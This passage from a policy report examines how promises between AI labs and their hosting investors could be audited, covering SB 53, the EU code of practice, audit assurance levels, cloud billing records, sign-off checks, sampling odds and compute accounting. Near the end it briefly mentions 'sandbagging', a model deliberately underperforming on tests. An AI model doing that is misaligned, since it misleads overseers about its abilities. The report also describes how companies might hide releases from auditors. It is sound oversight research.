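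These laws apply to technology investors mainly when they develop models themselves. Google must comply for Gemini, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia must comply for any sufficiently large model they develop. Under SB 53, hosting or reselling a lab's model doesn't make a company the model's developer. Owning 14.6 percent of Anthropic doesn't make Amazon an affiliate of the lab either, because the law defines affiliates by control. The New York and Illinois laws also apply to large frontier developers.

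This leaves a gap when a model's weights are stolen from the company hosting them. Suppose criminals stole Claude's weights from an Amazon data centre and used them in an attack that killed people. SB 53 would require Anthropic to tell California within 15 days of discovering the incident. It would put no such duty on Amazon, even if Amazon's engineers noticed the theft first. Amazon's contract with Anthropic may well require it to report the theft, but neither the state nor the public could enforce that requirement.

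SB 53's whistleblower protections have the same limit. They cover staff who work on serious safety risks at a frontier developer. An engineer at a company that only hosts the model would have to rely on more general employment law.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and has stricter rules for the most powerful ones. Providers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it that year, but Meta refused.

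The code's safety chapter requires signatories to bring in qualified, independent evaluators for their most powerful models. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched properly and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because frontier AI has so few evaluators.

These evaluators test models and don't audit companies' conduct. The EU's AI Office can do some of that auditing itself by demanding documents and ordering evaluations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, hundreds of times the American maximum for a first violation.

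The act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Amazon sells Claude under Anthropic's name, so Anthropic remains the provider. An investor could become a provider by heavily retraining a lab's model. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used for the original training, far more than most customers or cloud companies would use in retraining. An investor that builds a product on a lab's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot, has separate duties for the product.

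Britain has no comparable law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules. Among other gaps, there are no legal powers to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. A legal right of access would make a difference because the British AI Security Institute still depends largely on the labs' consent for its tests.

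The report is advice, which the government can reject. If a law resulted, Parliament would decide whether it applied to Amazon or Microsoft as hosts. A right to inspect models could cover the data centres that run them as well as the labs that trained them.

| Measure | Outside check | Does it reach an investor that hosts or resells a lab's model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not explicitly; Google and Nvidia signed for their own technology |
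| California, SB 53 | None required, but developers must disclose how far they used one | Only for its own models |
| New York, RAISE Act | No annual audit | Only for its own models |
| Illinois | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Apparently only for its own models |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Only for its own models, or one it has retrained heavily |
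| UK committee report | Recommended, not yet law | Undecided |

Lawmakers could write laws that cover hosts. Under SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a company renting out enough computing power to train a very large model would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut the work down. The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, contains neither requirement.

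## How a joint safety commitment could be verified, step by step

No law yet requires anyone to check a promise between a lab and the company that hosts its models. The two companies could still agree to a check in their contract. Researchers have published detailed designs for such checks, mostly for single companies, but the designs cover much of what a joint promise would need.

### How sure an auditor can be

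Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from audits that mostly take the company's word to audits that could detect a determined attempt by the company to deceive.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
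|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Sloppy work and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
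| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

A promise to review models before release fits level 2 best. One of the paper's sample conclusions for that level is "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". But a level 2 auditor assumes that the company isn't hiding anything, and nobody had submitted Microsoft's test deployment in India for review. To catch something similar, the auditor would have to use a level 3 method and look for undeclared releases.

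The people behind the proposal have some stake in a large market for audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that argues for outside audits, Fortune (2026) reported at its launch. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Several of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

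### Options for a compliance review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe a narrower check, in which an outsider examines whether a company is following its own safety framework. They leave aside whether the framework is any good, so a company could pass by following a useless rule perfectly. They suggest three packages:

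| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, plus an AI evaluation firm | The same, plus specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
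| If the company fails | No delay | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until it complies in a wider set of areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think that leading labs could manage either of the first two packages on their first attempt. For a joint commitment, the minimalist package would be nearly useless, because a reviewer who saw only charts and minutes could confirm that a joint safety board existed, but not that anyone consulted it before a launch. Approval emails and system logs are much better evidence of consultation.

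The paper's most useful idea for a joint promise is to break a vague commitment into "controls", specific measures that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. The reviewer then tests a random selection of them.

By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. But a review of Anthropic alone wouldn't show whether Amazon had kept its side of a joint promise.

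### What the investor's cloud records can prove

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers to help regulate AI, much as they use banks to catch money launderers. Providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, check who the customers were and what they were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules.

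Cloud providers already collect much of the data needed for verification, because they bill customers by what hardware they rent and for how long. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter these records. Providers can also often work out what type of job is running from its pattern of activity. In one research dataset, software told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn, however, that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

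A provider that only rents out chips normally can't see which model a customer runs, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. An investor that sells a lab's model through its own service can see more. For example, Amazon charges Bedrock customers according to the model they use, so it should be able to tell from its records when customers first used a new model.

These records are valuable partly because the investor makes them for its own business, usually before anyone knows that an auditor will want them. The lab can't edit them, and although the investor could, if it deleted a record of paid use it would have to explain where the money came from. The investor's logs are especially believable if they show that it released a model without approval, because that evidence is against its own interest.

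The investor isn't neutral, however. Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked labs and cloud providers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny of these partnerships and possibly a whistleblower scheme. An investor's records are therefore better evidence when the two companies are in dispute than when both wanted an early launch. The records may also be less detailed for a free trial, which produces no bill.

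### An illustration: two signatures before release

Suppose a lab and its investor promise that no model above a set capability level will go on the investor's cloud until reviewers from both companies have signed off on it. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

The promise needs tightening before anyone can check it. The contract should name the test that measures the capability and the score that triggers a review. It should count any use by people outside the two companies as a release, including a small trial in one country. It should also specify how much retraining turns an approved model into a new one. An auditor could then check four claims:

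| Claim | Evidence from the lab | Evidence from the investor |
|---|---|---|
| The list of releases is complete | Release records | Usage and billing logs |
| The lab tested the same version that it released | Test results and a fingerprint of the tested version | A fingerprint of the version on its servers |
| Both reviewers signed before outsiders used the model | Its reviewer's dated sign-off | Its reviewer's dated sign-off and the time of the first outside request |
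| The reviewers had the test results when they signed | The message that sent the results | The record of its reviewer opening them |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a computer calculates from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The auditor can compare two fingerprints without seeing the model. The chips might eventually supply some of this proof. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could help verify that a model in use has passed an evaluation.

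A company in trouble might backdate a missing sign-off. To prevent this, both companies' systems could automatically send the auditor a copy of each sign-off on the day it is made.

The auditor should also take data directly from the companies' systems instead of relying on files staff have prepared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment that shows how far people may go to fool an inspector. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro illegally sent equipment to China and replaced it with non-working replicas bearing copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

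### Choosing and paying the auditor

Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor own no shares in the company it audits, and that its pay not depend on its findings. It also shouldn't rely heavily on one client. Other industries often treat 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as the point where reliance on one client becomes risky, though this threshold may be too strict for AI, which has so few companies to audit.

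For a joint promise, these rules have to cover both companies, because an auditor with no ties to Anthropic could still have a large consulting contract with Amazon. The Big Four accounting firms are therefore less obvious candidates than they appear in Homewood and colleagues' packages. Ernst & Young, for example, has long audited both Amazon and Google's parent company.

Neither company should be able to pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. In the illustration, both could pay a fixed sum into a fund, and an independent trustee could choose the auditor for three years. The system that worked in Gujarat included assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. They don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want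 progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### How many releases to check

Say the lab puts 40 models above the threshold on the investor's cloud in a year, counting new versions and trials, and 2 of them skip the review. The auditor checks 10 of the 40 at random, leaving 30 unchecked. One of the two offending releases has a 30 in 40 chance of being among the unchecked ones. If it is, the other has a 29 in 39 chance. The chance of missing both is therefore

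(30/40) × (29/39) = 0.56

so the auditor has a 44 percent chance of finding at least one. If the auditor checks 20, the chance of missing both falls to (20/40) × (19/39) = 0.24, and the chance of finding at least one rises to 76 percent.

| Releases checked, out of 40 | If 1 skipped review | If 2 skipped review | If 8 skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | Over 99% |
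| 30 | 75% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small sample will probably expose a company that habitually skips reviews, but it could easily miss one that skipped only one or two. Those rare skips may matter most, because a company is most tempted to skip a review when a big launch is running late.

With only 40 releases, the auditor might as well check all the signatures, since comparing the dates would take a few days at most. Sampling makes more sense for more demanding work, such as re-running the capability tests or interviewing the reviewers. The auditor could choose some releases at random and add every one that was part of a major product launch.

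Re-running a test won't always give the same result. Suppose a model needs review if it can solve at least 50 percent of a certain type of problem, and its true ability is 48 percent. On a fresh set of 100 problems, it would still score 50 or more by luck over a third of the time. The auditor couldn't fairly accuse the lab of cheating based on one such result. The companies could avoid most of these arguments by also requiring signatures for any model that scores ten points or less below the threshold.

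A second auditor should repeat some of the first one's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as a way for an oversight body to judge the quality of audits.

### A release that isn't on the list

The sampling figures assume that all 40 releases are on the list. If the lab leaves off the two that skipped review, the auditor sees 38 releases, all with both signatures, and would find nothing wrong even after checking every one.

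Financial auditors have the same problem. As the audit software company Fieldguide explains, an unrecorded transaction leaves nothing in the books to test, so the auditor has to start from evidence outside the books, such as a supplier's statement. The American standard on audit evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over that information.

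The auditor can check the lab's list of models against the investor's usage log, much as a financial auditor checks a company's records against a supplier's statement. If the log contains 40 models and the lab's list has only 38 of them, the auditor can ask about the missing two.

If each company accidentally left out one release in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one release in a hundred would be missing from both logs. But comparing the logs would not detect a release that both companies had agreed to leave out.

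The auditor can make this harder by measuring how much computing power the companies have used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method, called compute accounting. The auditor adds up the declared uses it has verified, then compares the total with the chips' capacity. If the verified uses account for 97 percent of the capacity, any hidden work must fit into the other 3 percent.

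That may rule out a large secret training run, but a trial with a few thousand users could easily go undetected. The accounting can also be wrong by more than 3 percent. Training often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips might do 50 percent more work than the company declared even if no one cheated. And a lab that uses several cloud providers could run the hidden model on another one, so the auditor would need figures from all of them.

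Researchers are working on better evidence of how AI chips are used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips, so that a checker can later test what the owner declared. The method doesn't look for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses re-running parts of a declared job to check it, but storing the data needed for this could expose users' private information.

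Some of the best leads may come from outside both companies. For example, an auditor who had read the early complaint about Sydney could have asked Microsoft which model Sydney ran on.

### What the auditor should publish

Homewood and colleagues' options for publication range from nothing to a detailed report with planned fixes. For this promise, a few numbers would tell the public most of what it needed to know:

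- how many releases were on each company's list, and how many matched
- how many had both signatures before outsiders used the model
- how many tests the auditor re-ran, and how many gave a clearly different result
- which records either company refused to provide

None of these reveals how a model works. If a number might reveal an unannounced product, the auditor could delay publishing that number for a few months.

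Both boards should get the full report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own summary if the auditor confirms that the summary is fair. They would also have auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The auditor also needs the right to disclose that a company removed evidence from the report. METR had this right at Anthropic.

### What happens after a breach

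The contract should specify the consequences in advance, because neither company will want to confront its partner during a launch. The simplest consequence is to take the model off the cloud until both reviewers have signed. The companies could also agree to delay the next release, as in Homewood and colleagues' stricter packages.

A fine has to be large enough to make up for the breaches that nobody finds. If skipping two reviews earned a company an extra $100 million and the auditor had a 44 percent chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed about $226 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a 76 percent chance, $132 million would be enough, so better checking allows smaller, more realistic fines to work.

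Someone also has to impose the penalty. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers can easily cut off a customer, but a provider that has invested in the customer would lose money by doing so, and it won't penalize itself if it breaks the promise. The companies could authorize the trustee who appoints the auditor to collect the fine from money both had paid in beforehand.

The lab could also put the promise in its published safety framework. If the lab then broke it, California's attorney general could probably take action against the lab under SB 53, though not against an investor that only hosted the model.

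### What an auditor still couldn't tell

Even a very good auditor would struggle to detect private pressure. If the investor's chief executive tells the lab's chief executive by phone that a delay would damage the partnership, the logs will record only that both reviewers signed the next day. Homewood and colleagues warn that once staff know a reviewer will read their messages, they may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. The auditor could look for indirect signs, such as reviews that get shorter ahead of the investor's product launches or reviewers who lose their role after objecting, but both can have innocent explanations.

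The quality of a review is also hard to judge. A reviewer who signs two minutes after receiving a 200-page report clearly hasn't read it, but waiting a week doesn't prove that a reviewer has. If the reviewers approve all 40 models, they could be lax, or all 40 could have been ready. One way to find out would be to give the reviewers a fictional model with a serious flaw in its test results and see whether they object, much as airports test their screeners with fake weapons.

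Two signatures don't make a model safe, because the test may measure the wrong thing, or the model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An auditor could truthfully report that the companies had kept their promise, and the model could still cause a disaster later.

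Whistleblowers can help most with the first two problems, since people who were present may know about a threat or a careless review that left no record. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer what they haven't told senior managers, but that many keep quiet because they fear retaliation or think speaking would break a confidentiality agreement. They suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews. In the illustration, both companies could also promise in writing not to enforce confidentiality agreements against anyone who reports to the auditor. The promise would have to cover the investor's engineers as well as the lab's, because SB 53 protects only a developer's own staff.

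A whistleblower can be mistaken or have a grudge, so the auditor should treat a report as a reason to look for records, not as proof.

Board minutes can show what executives told the directors about a review, and the auditor can compare that with the sign-offs. This would quickly settle a dispute like the one over how many GPT-4 features the joint board had approved. But companies write their own minutes, often briefly and with a lawyer's help, and the minutes rarely record what two chief executives said to each other on the phone.
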